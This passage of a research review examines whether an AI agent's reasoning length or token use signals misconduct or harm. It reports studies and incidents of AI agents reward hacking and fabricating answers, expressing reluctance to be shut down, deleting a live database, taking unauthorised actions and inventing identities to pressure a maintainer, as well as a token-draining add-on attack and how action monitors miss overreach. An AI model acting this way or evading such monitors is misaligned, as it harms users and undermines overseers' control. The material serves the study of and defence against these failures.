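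Run length might warn of mistakes, but there is little reason to expect it to catch cheating. *U-Space* includes a small test on responses that try to trick a grader, for example by flattering it or inventing citations. Response length distinguished them from other responses with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The researchers supplied these responses, so the test doesn't show how long a model's own attempts to cheat would be, but many of these tricks take few words.

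When a calibrated alarm goes off, it is sensible to start by running the agent again. If the two runs disagree, at least one is wrong and a person should review them. If they agree, the operator can be somewhat more confident, though a model with a systematic error will repeat it. Hägele and colleagues point out that rerunning is often impractical once an agent acts in the world, because many actions are irreversible. If the job includes sending payments or deleting files, the operator would need to check the agent's plan before it acts, however short the run.

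## Does more reasoning lead to worse conduct?

The fourth claim for compute as a risk signal was that models behave worse the longer they reason. Researchers have tested this by giving the same model the same tasks at different levels of reasoning effort. Misconduct rose with effort in some experiments, fell in others, and hardly changed in several. Whether it rises or falls depends on the task and the model, and probably most of all on whether cheating takes less work than doing the task.

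### Questions about being switched off

Much of the worry that more reasoning leads to worse conduct comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a search for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. The team compared shorter and longer reasoning in two ways. In the forced set-up, the prompt combined a token budget with keywords ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink"; for OpenAI's models, the team used the low, medium and high effort settings. In the natural set-up, the prompt asked the model to work step by step without mentioning a budget, and the team drew five answers to each question and ranked them by reasoning length. Only the forced set-up can show that adding reasoning changes the answers.

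One group of tasks placed a trivial question among irrelevant material. For example, a prompt might say that you have an apple and an orange, add several sentences about probabilities, and ask how many fruits you have. In both set-ups, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% when it reasoned at length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, but only in the natural set-up. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable. There was no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

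These are errors, not misconduct, and whatever caused them may also have caused some of the long reasoning. In *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), models reasoned more and were less accurate when distractors closely resembled the question. Longer distractors did not lengthen the output, so the models apparently used the extra tokens to work out whether the distractor mattered.

The concern about conduct comes from one of the 15 safety questionnaires that Gema and colleagues also gave the models. One of its questions is how the model feels about developers unplugging it because they have built a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it stayed at 71–72%. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4's answers tended to dismiss the idea that it had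 a preference about being turned off. With a large reasoning budget, they often expressed reluctance, along with doubt about whether the feeling was real.

This is thin evidence about conduct, because a model can state a preference to keep running without disobeying anyone. The team singled out this questionnaire because its trends were the clearest, and most of the others gave flat or noisy results. Factors other than reasoning can also shift the answers easily. When Lee and colleagues added an unrelated chat history to questions from the same collection, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.4% to 53.7%, more than twice the change that reasoning made in Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and later experiments measure what models do.

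### Chances to cheat

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures how often models cheat in eight scenarios that give them the opportunity. In these scenarios, specification gaming amounts to reward hacking. In a data-entry job, one of the files describing the tasks is empty, and an automatic check covers only the format of each answer. A model cheats if it makes up an answer without mentioning the empty file. In a sales job, there are too few valid sales to meet a quota, and a model cheats if it logs invalid ones to reach it. In each of two coding scenarios, one test expects a wrong output, and a model cheats if its program passes that test.

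Averaged over the scenarios, all six models cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low. For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. The other three models used their built-in effort settings. If effort made no difference, six independent models would all show an increase by chance only one time in 64. But these six were tested on the same scenarios and some share a developer, so their results aren't independent, and for three of them the error bars at the two effort levels overlapped. A small average increase is still the most likely interpretation.

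The average combines effects that go in opposite directions. Every model had at least one scenario in which it cheated less at high effort. In the sales job, more reasoning made the Claude models cheat less but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheat more. The Claude models also cheated least with a little reasoning, and their rate with reasoning switched off was their highest or tied for it. A low count of reasoning tokens would therefore have been a misleading sign of low risk in the runs without reasoning.

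How developers train a model to reason had a clearer effect on its conduct than how long it reasons. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for good results. The trained models cheated between 32% and 170% more often. Averaged over models, the increase was 301% in the coding scenarios and 43% in the others. Some of the increase reflects greater capability, since the models without this training sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder scenarios to cheat. The result also means that comparisons between models could mislead about the effect of reasoning length. Models that reason at length have usually had this kind of training, so they might cheat more even if the length had no effect.

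### When cheating is the shorter route

If a shortcut takes less thought than the task, a cheating model should need less reasoning than an honest one, so less reasoning would be the warning sign. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a detector based on this idea, for models that hide a shortcut behind plausible reasoning. In one test, each mathematics problem came with an ID number that was secretly the answer. A model trained on these problems learned to copy the number while writing out what looked like an ordinary derivation.

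TRACE takes a finished piece of reasoning, cuts it off at various points and makes the model answer immediately from what is left. For mathematics problems, it draws five answers at each cut and records the share that earn the reward. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

score = ∫₀¹ R(x) dx

Here R(x) is the average reward when the model has only the first fraction x of its reasoning. Two invented models show how this works:

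| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating model's reward | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Honest model's reward | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of about 0.83 and 0.23. Both models earn the full reward in the end and may have written the same number of tokens, but the cheating model had its answer almost from the start.

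A high score could also mean that the question was easy, so Wang and colleagues used the model's average score before reward training as the threshold and classified responses above it as cheating. They planted loopholes in mathematics and coding tasks, trained small models to exploit them, and compared TRACE with a much larger model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. They scored both methods by F1, which combines the share of cheating responses caught with the share of flagged responses that were really cheating, and is 1 for a perfect detector. In one test on a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE scored almost 1.0 in mathematics and 0.6 in coding, while the larger model scored about 0.7 and less than 0.1.

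The length of the reasoning was useless for detecting cheating because it changed in much the same way during training in the cheating model and the honest one. TRACE therefore gives no reason to treat short runs as suspicious. TRACE measures how much of the reasoning the answer depended on, which a token meter can't do. It also takes extra compute and requires cutting the reasoning short and making the model continue from there, which a customer who receives only a summary and an encrypted copy cannot do.

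The method works best when the loophole is easy to use. When Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a short calculation that produced it, models took longer to learn the cheat and had to work through the calculation in their reasoning, where the larger model could spot it. The planted loopholes were also probably simpler than real ones. The team expects that penalising high scores during training would teach models to hide the cheat until the end of their reasoning.

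### Time to resist pressure

Extra reasoning might also help a model resist a bad influence. Gema and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zaremba and colleagues among the evidence that longer reasoning generally makes models more robust, and a small experiment in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) provides similar evidence.

So asked eight models to review company documents that contained ambiguous signs of a safety problem, such as accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters. In some trials, the instructions made maximising the company's profitability the model's main objective. With this instruction, the share of assessments that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points on average, and by 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini. A follow-up varied the reasoning effort of five models. For o4-mini, the profit instruction raised that share by about 20 points at low and default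 effort but by only 3 points at high effort. Three models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment resisted it at every effort level.

The follow-up, which So calls preliminary, had about 420 trials spread over five models, three effort levels and two sets of instructions, an average of about 14 trials per combination. At that size, a 20-point effect is about three trials. Of the two susceptible models, So gives the drop for only one.

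The main experiment did produce the kind of self-justification the claim predicts. Nearly every assessment acknowledged the risk, but the share that used financial arguments to dismiss it rose from 24.2% to 36.1% under the profit instruction. However, o4-mini produced fewer of these rationalisations at high effort, so an excuse in a model's reasoning isn't evidence that longer reasoning produced it.

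*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) more directly separates the effect of what a model reasons about from the effect of how much it reasons. It covers 285 dilemmas in which a model can put protecting one subject ahead of the overall consequences. Inserting an argument for protection into the reasoning made models more likely to make that choice. Letting them think for longer made several less likely to do so, but the effect was not consistent across all the models.

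A fall in harmful acts can also come from better planning. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5-mini played a deception game as an impostor who has to kill the other players. It won 58% of its matches at the original effort setting but only 21% (5 of 24) at high effort. At high effort, it repeatedly planned to postpone an attack until there would be no witnesses, which gave the other players time to complete their missions. The game required killing, so this wasn't misconduct. But an agent that waits until nobody is watching loses only if time is short, so the high-effort agent could be more dangerous outside such a game.

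### Experiments that found no difference

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, ran two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, on 14 office jobs at low and maximum effort. Each job included one item that the agent couldn't complete within the rules, and a forbidden tool that would complete it. In the invoice job, for example, the rules required the agent to suspend an invoice that had no contract, but the agent also had a manager-only tool that would force it through. In 840 runs, the agents never used the forbidden tool.

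Zero cases don't establish a rate of zero. If p is the chance of cheating in each run, setting the chance of n clean runs, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Xu and Wu ran each combination of effort level and task version 84 times on Terra and 56 times on Sol, so the upper limits on the rates are 3.50% for Terra and 5.21% for Sol. With 95% confidence, the rates at low and maximum effort differ by at most 4.30 percentage points on Terra and 6.38 on Sol.

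The agents were also tempted less often than the number of runs suggests. In many runs, a message told the agent that using the forbidden tool would count towards its target, but it usually arrived after the agent had set the blocked item aside. It came in time in only 30 runs, 28 at maximum effort and two at low effort. By the same formula, the upper limit for these runs is about 10% at maximum effort and 78% at low effort. The experiment is good evidence that these agents rarely use a forbidden tool on their own, but it provides almost no evidence about whether effort affects their response to an explicit incentive.

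Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, studied a milder fault, changing code that needs no change. They gave agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 61.5% of cases at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high, but this upward trend was not statistically significant. In the main experiment, with what appears to be the same set-up, the model scored 60.5% at extra-high effort. The two extra-high results therefore differ by 5.3 percentage points, more than the 4.3 points between low and extra-high effort.

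The wording of the instructions mattered far more. GPT-5.4 mini left finished code alone only 36.5% of the time when instructed to edit the code, but 88.5% of the time when instructed to reproduce the bug first and stop if there was nothing to fix. But the second instruction also made agents more likely to leave code alone when an earlier repair was incomplete.

A result of "no difference" between reasoning settings means little if the settings didn't change how much the model reasoned. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote a median of 420 reasoning tokens per turn with a budget of 32,000 per request, and 387 with a budget of 4,000. The researchers therefore treated the two settings as repeated samples of one model. In Xu and Wu's experiment, the setting did change the reasoning, with the median length on Terra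 rising from 72 tokens at low effort to 408 at maximum effort. But most of the tokens were text the agents read, so total tokens rose by only about 17%, and a count of all tokens would barely have shown the change in effort.

### Current models in teams

In the most recent comparison, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models at both their default setting and high effort, in small teams where a scripted teammate caused trouble. Two groups of tests measured whether a model resists a teammate's push for an unsafe shortcut and whether it reports a teammate's misconduct. Average scores on these two groups changed by at most 0.6 points. The leading models already passed at least 93% of the tests, so their scores could not have risen much. They could have fallen a lot, however, so the result counts against the idea that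 more reasoning makes conduct worse.

Effort made more difference in two other groups of tests. In the takeover tests, a weaker model has already cheated or written a false record, and the tested model has to correct the work and tell the team. In the negotiation tests, the tested model has to hold out for the best joint deal against a teammate who threatens to leave. The table gives the scores in percent.

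| Model | Takeover, default | Takeover, high effort | Negotiation, default | Negotiation, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98 | 96 | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84 | 93 | 16 | 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89 | 91 | 19 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 | 79 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67 | 76 | 15 | 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81 | 92 | 10 | 9 |

At high effort, five of the six models were better at correcting inherited cheating, although the margins of error are wide (about 16 points either way for each of Opus 5.5's scores). All six did worse in negotiation. Wu and colleagues matched runs of the same task and found 66 pairs in which the model gave in only at high effort and 37 in which it gave in only at the default setting.

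Giving in to a colleague isn't misconduct, and the deals that the leading models accepted under pressure still had about 95% of the best possible joint value. Giving in would matter more if the colleague wanted something harmful. When asked to disable a required software test, Opus 5.5 approved the request in 22% of runs when one teammate made it, and in 43–48% when four or more backed it.

### Finding a loophole and using it

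These results are easier to reconcile if cheating takes two steps:

chance of cheating = chance of finding the loophole × chance of using it once found

More reasoning could increase a model's ability to misbehave while reducing its willingness to do so. In the invented example below, extra effort makes a model better at finding hidden loopholes but less willing to cheat.

| Loophole | Effort | Finds it | Uses it once found | Cheats |
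|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | Low | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Obvious | High | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Hidden | Low | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Hidden | High | 60% | 20% | 12% |

With the same change, the model cheats less on one task and four times as much on the other.

Some of the evidence fits this. In So's experiment, the model was shown the profit instruction directly, so reasoning could affect only how it responded, and o4-mini behaved better with more reasoning. In the data-entry scenario, a model has to investigate. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the empty file, opened the program that would check its work, saw that it tested only the format, and then invented a summary. But none of these experiments measured the two steps separately for loopholes, so this remains a hypothesis.

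The second step also differs between models, as the sales job showed. More reasoning doesn't always mean a more thorough search. On tasks that required models to notice work nobody had been assigned, Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote 26% more tokens per run at high effort than at the default setting, but made 54 tool calls instead of 89. It read less of the team's shared files and missed problems it had caught at the default setting. Reading less might also make it miss a loophole in those files.

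Long reasoning alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent is more or less likely to cheat. Predicting that requires knowing how easy it was to cheat on the task and how the particular model behaves when it has the chance.

An operator who knows that much can often do better by changing the task than by changing the effort setting. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use a given exploit, cheating fell to nearly zero in the sales job, though it fell less in the coding scenarios. In the data-entry job, permission to skip an impossible task brought the cheating rate below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still cheated 7% of the time. But the researchers knew what to forbid because they had built the loopholes themselves, and an operator often won't know.

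## Does token use track the severity of harm in deployed agents?

Suppose a company runs two coding agents. The first is fixing a login fault in a test system when it finds a credential that also works on the live system. After only 5,000 tokens, it deletes the live database, and the company loses its customers' records. The second uses 50 million tokens to rewrite a program in a test copy that nobody depends on. The result is useless, but the company loses only some money. If token count were the measure of risk, the second run would be rated ten thousand times as risky as the first.

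The fifth claim for compute as a signal was that heavy use tends to go with high stakes. The two invented cases show why this link might be weak, because the severity of the harm in them depended on what the agent had permission to do, which systems it could reach and whether anyone could undo the damage. Two invented cases can't refute a claim about what usually happens, however.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

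The first case closely resembles a real incident. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding program Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

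The deletion took a single call to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026), the founder of PocketOS blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway let one call wipe a storage volume without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the agent's credential had permissions broad enough to reach the live environment from the test one. A narrower credential or a confirmation step could have prevented the loss, and separate backups would have made the data easier to restore. None of these safeguards would have changed how many tokens the agent needed to write the command.

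The severity of the harm changed after the run was over. PocketOS at first thought the data was gone and began rebuilding it by hand. Tom's Hardware (2026) then reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, and had broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. The same run now appeared to have caused a long outage rather than a permanent loss.

At the other extreme, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they read about 2 billion tokens, and the work cost $20,000. The agents had no active human supervision, but nobody yet relied on the new program, so a bad mistake would mostly have wasted the money.

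### Risk and autonomy in a million tool calls

Individual cases show that token use can fail to track the severity of harm, but not how often this happens. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) has the most relevant data on agents in ordinary use. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other businesses use to run Claude in their own products. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant no consequences if the action went wrong, and 10 meant that it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant that it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

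The table shows some of the clusters that Anthropic picked out as extreme on one score or the other.

| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
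| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking automatically that a system is healthy | 1.1 | 8.0 |

An agent that moves chemicals on request can do more damage than one that checks a server all night on its own. Across all the clusters, autonomy varied widely while risk was mostly low, and few clusters were high on both. Autonomy alone is therefore a poor guide to risk. The table can't be used to calculate a correlation, because Anthropic chose its clusters for being extreme.

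Only 0.8% of the calls in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure could support the fifth claim, because a long run makes many calls. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including at least one irreversible call. But most irreversible actions are harmless, and the chance of one surely varies between calls. An agent that answers customers may send an email in every short run, while an agent that edits a test copy could make thousands of calls without doing anything permanent.

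Anthropic measured how long agents work using a separate dataset, drawn from Claude Code, where it can follow a session from start to finish. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better models.

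Longer turns don't necessarily use more tokens. An agent may use none while it waits ten minutes for a test to finish, or use many in a short time by splitting its work among several subagents. Turns of the same length can also use different numbers of tokens because models write at different speeds. One version of Opus 4.6 writes 2.5 times as fast as the regular one.

The larger problem is that Anthropic couldn't link the API calls into runs, so it never compared the risk of an action with the length or token use of its run, a comparison needed to test the fifth claim. The risk scores are also limited because Claude judged each call from its context and often couldn't tell a real action from a simulated one. Several of the riskiest clusters looked like security tests. Average scores can also hide a single disastrous call among thousands of low-risk ones.

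The study provides some indirect support for the claim. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. If complex tasks also use more tokens, heavy token use will tend to come with less supervision, so more of the agent's mistakes may go uncaught. However, approving fewer actions manually doesn't always mean less oversight. In Claude Code, experienced users approved more actions automatically than new users did, but they interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

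### Unauthorised actions in AISI's tests

The tests that AISI ran in July 2026 are a good place to check whether severe misconduct comes with unusual compute. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations outside the test.

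Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI names several causes. The agents kept searching for a way through a hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible by the permitted route. They also had internet access, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) disagreed about what mattered most. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute stressed that people had given the agents the tools and access to hack. Marius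 Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, was more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing routes nobody authorised. Neither point depends on how much compute the agents used.

There are hints that the runs where agents misbehaved used many tokens. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) describes a timeline from AISI's technical report in which the most serious run spans 34.5 hours. A reader's comment on *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) says that Mythos 5 didn't solve the challenge in any of the runs where it misbehaved, and lists running out of tokens among the reasons. The comment is a weak source, and agents that fail a hard task often run out of tokens without misbehaving.

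A run of 34.5 hours may not be unusual for this kind of work, either. GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, a different simulated network, was 42.6 hours. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports 212,840 messages across the 122 runs, or about 1,745 per run, but doesn't separate the ten offending runs from the rest. None of these accounts compares the compute used by the two groups, so they don't establish a link.

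AISI could use its own logs to test whether token use is linked to offending runs. Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten offending runs, so a comparison across all seven models might only reflect how many tokens that model tends to use. A better test would calculate the AUROC of token use within Mythos 5, comparing its nine offending runs with its 34 others. With only nine offending runs, the result would be imprecise, but it would still be more evidence than anyone has published.

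AISI discovered the incident through network traffic, not token use. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. AISI is now adding finer controls on internet access, along with monitoring that can block forbidden actions during a test.

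### When the bill is the harm

Token use directly measures one kind of harm, which is wasted spending. An agent stuck in a loop may damage nothing and still leave its owner with a large bill. In the earlier example of a growing prompt, the agent read 1,475,000 tokens over 50 turns. If it gets stuck and continues to turn 200, it reads 20.9 million, about 14 times as many. At GPT-5's prices and with perfect caching, the input cost rises from about 25 cents to $2.84. The extra cost is trivial for one agent, but a thousand agents with the same fault would waste about $2,600.

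Users already watch for waste. In Anthropic's analysis of why people interrupt Claude Code, 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Milder waste, such as repeated file views in coding runs that use many tokens, is harder to notice because the agent still seems to be making progress.

An attacker can also inflate an agent's token use. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a malicious add-on for OpenClaw, a popular agent program that runs on the user's computer. The add-on disguised pointless work as a verification procedure. It usually still delivered the right answer, so a user who looked only at the answer would have had no reason to suspect anything.

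Under the attack tested by Dong and colleagues, agents on three models read between 2.7 and 16.4 times as many tokens as for an ordinary request. The largest increase was on Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 13,337 tokens to 218,697, which raised the cost from about 2 cents to 29 cents. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a script to do the tedious part and stayed below three times its usual input. These multiples are approximate because the comparison was with typical requests, not with the same task done honestly. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the attack increased token use six- to sevenfold, and about ninefold at most.

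Even here, an alarm needs to compare each request with earlier ones of the same kind. The worst attack used about 219,000 tokens, while agents repairing software often use more than a million per solved task, so a single limit for all of a company's agents would either miss the attack or interrupt most of the repairs. Comparing similar requests would expose a sixteenfold increase, but perhaps not a 2.7-fold one, since ordinary coding runs on the same task often differ by a factor of two.

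A spending cap is simpler and more dependable. It limits the loss from a loop, an attack or a badly worded request without anyone having to identify the cause. The owner has to set the cap for each job, because $20,000 may be a planned expense for building a compiler, but even $20 is a fault if the job is a weather report.

### Flagging the top one percent

For other kinds of harm, a company might still hope to narrow its search by checking the runs that used the most tokens. Suppose its agents complete a million runs, of which 100 are harmful, and an alarm flags the 1% that used the most tokens. Suppose also that a harmful run is ten times as likely to be flagged as the average run. This assumption is generous, since no data on deployed agents show a link that strong.

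The alarm flags 10,000 runs. The average run has a 1% chance of being flagged, so a harmful run, which is ten times as likely to be flagged, has a 10% chance. The alarm therefore catches 10 harmful runs, misses 90 and flags 9,990 harmless ones. At ten minutes per flagged log, review takes the company about 1,670 hours, or 167 hours for each harmful run it finds.

The alarm does better than chance, since a random sample of 10,000 runs would contain only one harmful run on average. But harm is so rare that even if all 100 harmful runs were in the top 1% by token use, reviewers would still have to read 9,900 false alarms out of 10,000.

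These figures count every harmful run equally. Suppose 90 of the 100 cost $1,000 each and the other ten cost $1 million each, for a total of $10.09 million. If the alarm catches the ten expensive runs, it catches 99% of the loss. If the expensive runs are all quick deletions, the alarm misses them, and the ten runs it catches account for 0.1%. Nobody has published the data a company would need to determine which case is closer to the truth for its own agents.

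A token limit can also raise the alarm too late, because it does so only once a run passes the limit. An agent can delete a database after 5,000 tokens, long before that point. By the time a reviewer looks at a long run, they can often only assess the damage.

### Checking permissions and actions

Claude Code's auto mode shows how an alarm can monitor an agent's actions directly. A separate check approves the agent's commands in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may read files and edit those in its own project without a check. Other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to a model that makes a quick decision, then reasons about anything it flagged. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Unlike TRACE, it doesn't need the agent's reasoning, and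 the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

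To apply these error rates to the million runs above, assume that each run includes ten checked actions and that each harmful run includes one harmful action. A harmless run then has a 3.9% chance (1 − 0.996¹⁰) of at least one false alarm. We can first narrow the search by permissions. Suppose that 5% of the runs can change live systems or send data outside the company, and that these include 90 of the 100 harmful runs. Both figures are invented, but harmful runs should be concentrated among these runs because an agent without such access can do much less damage.

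| Alarm | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by token use | 10 | 9,990 |
| Any run with wide permissions | 90 | 49,910 |
| Check on actions, all runs | 83 | about 39,300 |
| Check on actions, only runs with wide permissions | about 75 | about 2,000 |

The check on actions, applied to every run, catches eight times as many harmful runs as the token alarm but raises four times as many false alarms. Each false alarm is much less disruptive, because when auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way to do the job. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The check also comes before the action, so a correct alarm prevents the harm. Combining the check with permissions catches more harmful runs than the token alarm and raises fewer false alarms.

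The advantage depends on how clear the agent's instructions are. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test whose designers put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode missed 81% of the overreaching actions and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones. At those rates, the check would catch 19 of the 100 harmful runs and raise at least one false alarm in 89% of the harmless ones. The miss rate was high partly because some harmful actions never reached the checking model. Among harmful actions of the kind that should go to it, the miss rate was 70.3%. Real jobs are probably less ambiguous than this test, but an operator whose agents work next to sensitive systems shouldn't rely on the 17% figure.

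Anthropic graded the severity of harm from 0 to 10 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The score depends on how far the damage extends and whether anyone can reverse it, not on how much work the agent did. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an unrequested action that scored 7 or more, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they did.

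The same article contains the best evidence that long sessions are more dangerous, but the added danger comes from human reviewers, who miss more dangerous commands as a session goes on. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to approve an agent's commands and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers blocked only 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change with session length. A company that relies on people to approve commands should therefore count the requests each reviewer has already answered rather than the tokens used, because an agent can use millions of tokens between requests.

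## Why laws count training compute, and what inference scaling does to that count

Several laws on advanced AI treat the compute used to train a model as a sign of danger, but don't count the compute an agent uses on a task. They set training-compute thresholds, above which a developer takes on extra duties. Critics argue that these thresholds will miss dangerous models because a developer or user can now improve a model's performance by using more inference compute. This criticism alone doesn't show that regulators should watch inference compute instead.

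### Why regulators chose training compute

For years, models improved predictably as developers trained them with more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call this relationship the bedrock of legal thresholds for training compute. Regulators used training compute to identify potentially dangerous models early because it was related to general capability and easy to calculate.

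A developer can estimate it from the plan for a training run. The European Commission (2025) gives a formula for standard language models in its guidelines for developers:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and the result by six. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10²² operations. The rule of thumb for running a model uses two instead of six, because training also works backwards through the model to adjust its parameters. Alternatively, the developer can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

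Few organisations cross the thresholds by accident, because training runs that large cost millions of dollars. One of the Commission's examples of the chip method uses H100 chips, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes they run at half that speed. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 23 days on 10,000 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $11 million, and a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $112 million. University groups and small companies rarely spend that much on one model.

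Large training runs are also hard to hide. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) points out that training works best with all the chips in one place, so a government can look for new models by watching the largest data centres. Inference is easier to spread across many sites. A large training run could still be hidden, however, and *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission, discusses how difficult it is to verify undeclared runs.

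### The thresholds in December 2026

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Status | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Enforceable with fines since August 2, 2026 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Enacted in September 2025 | Publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
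| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

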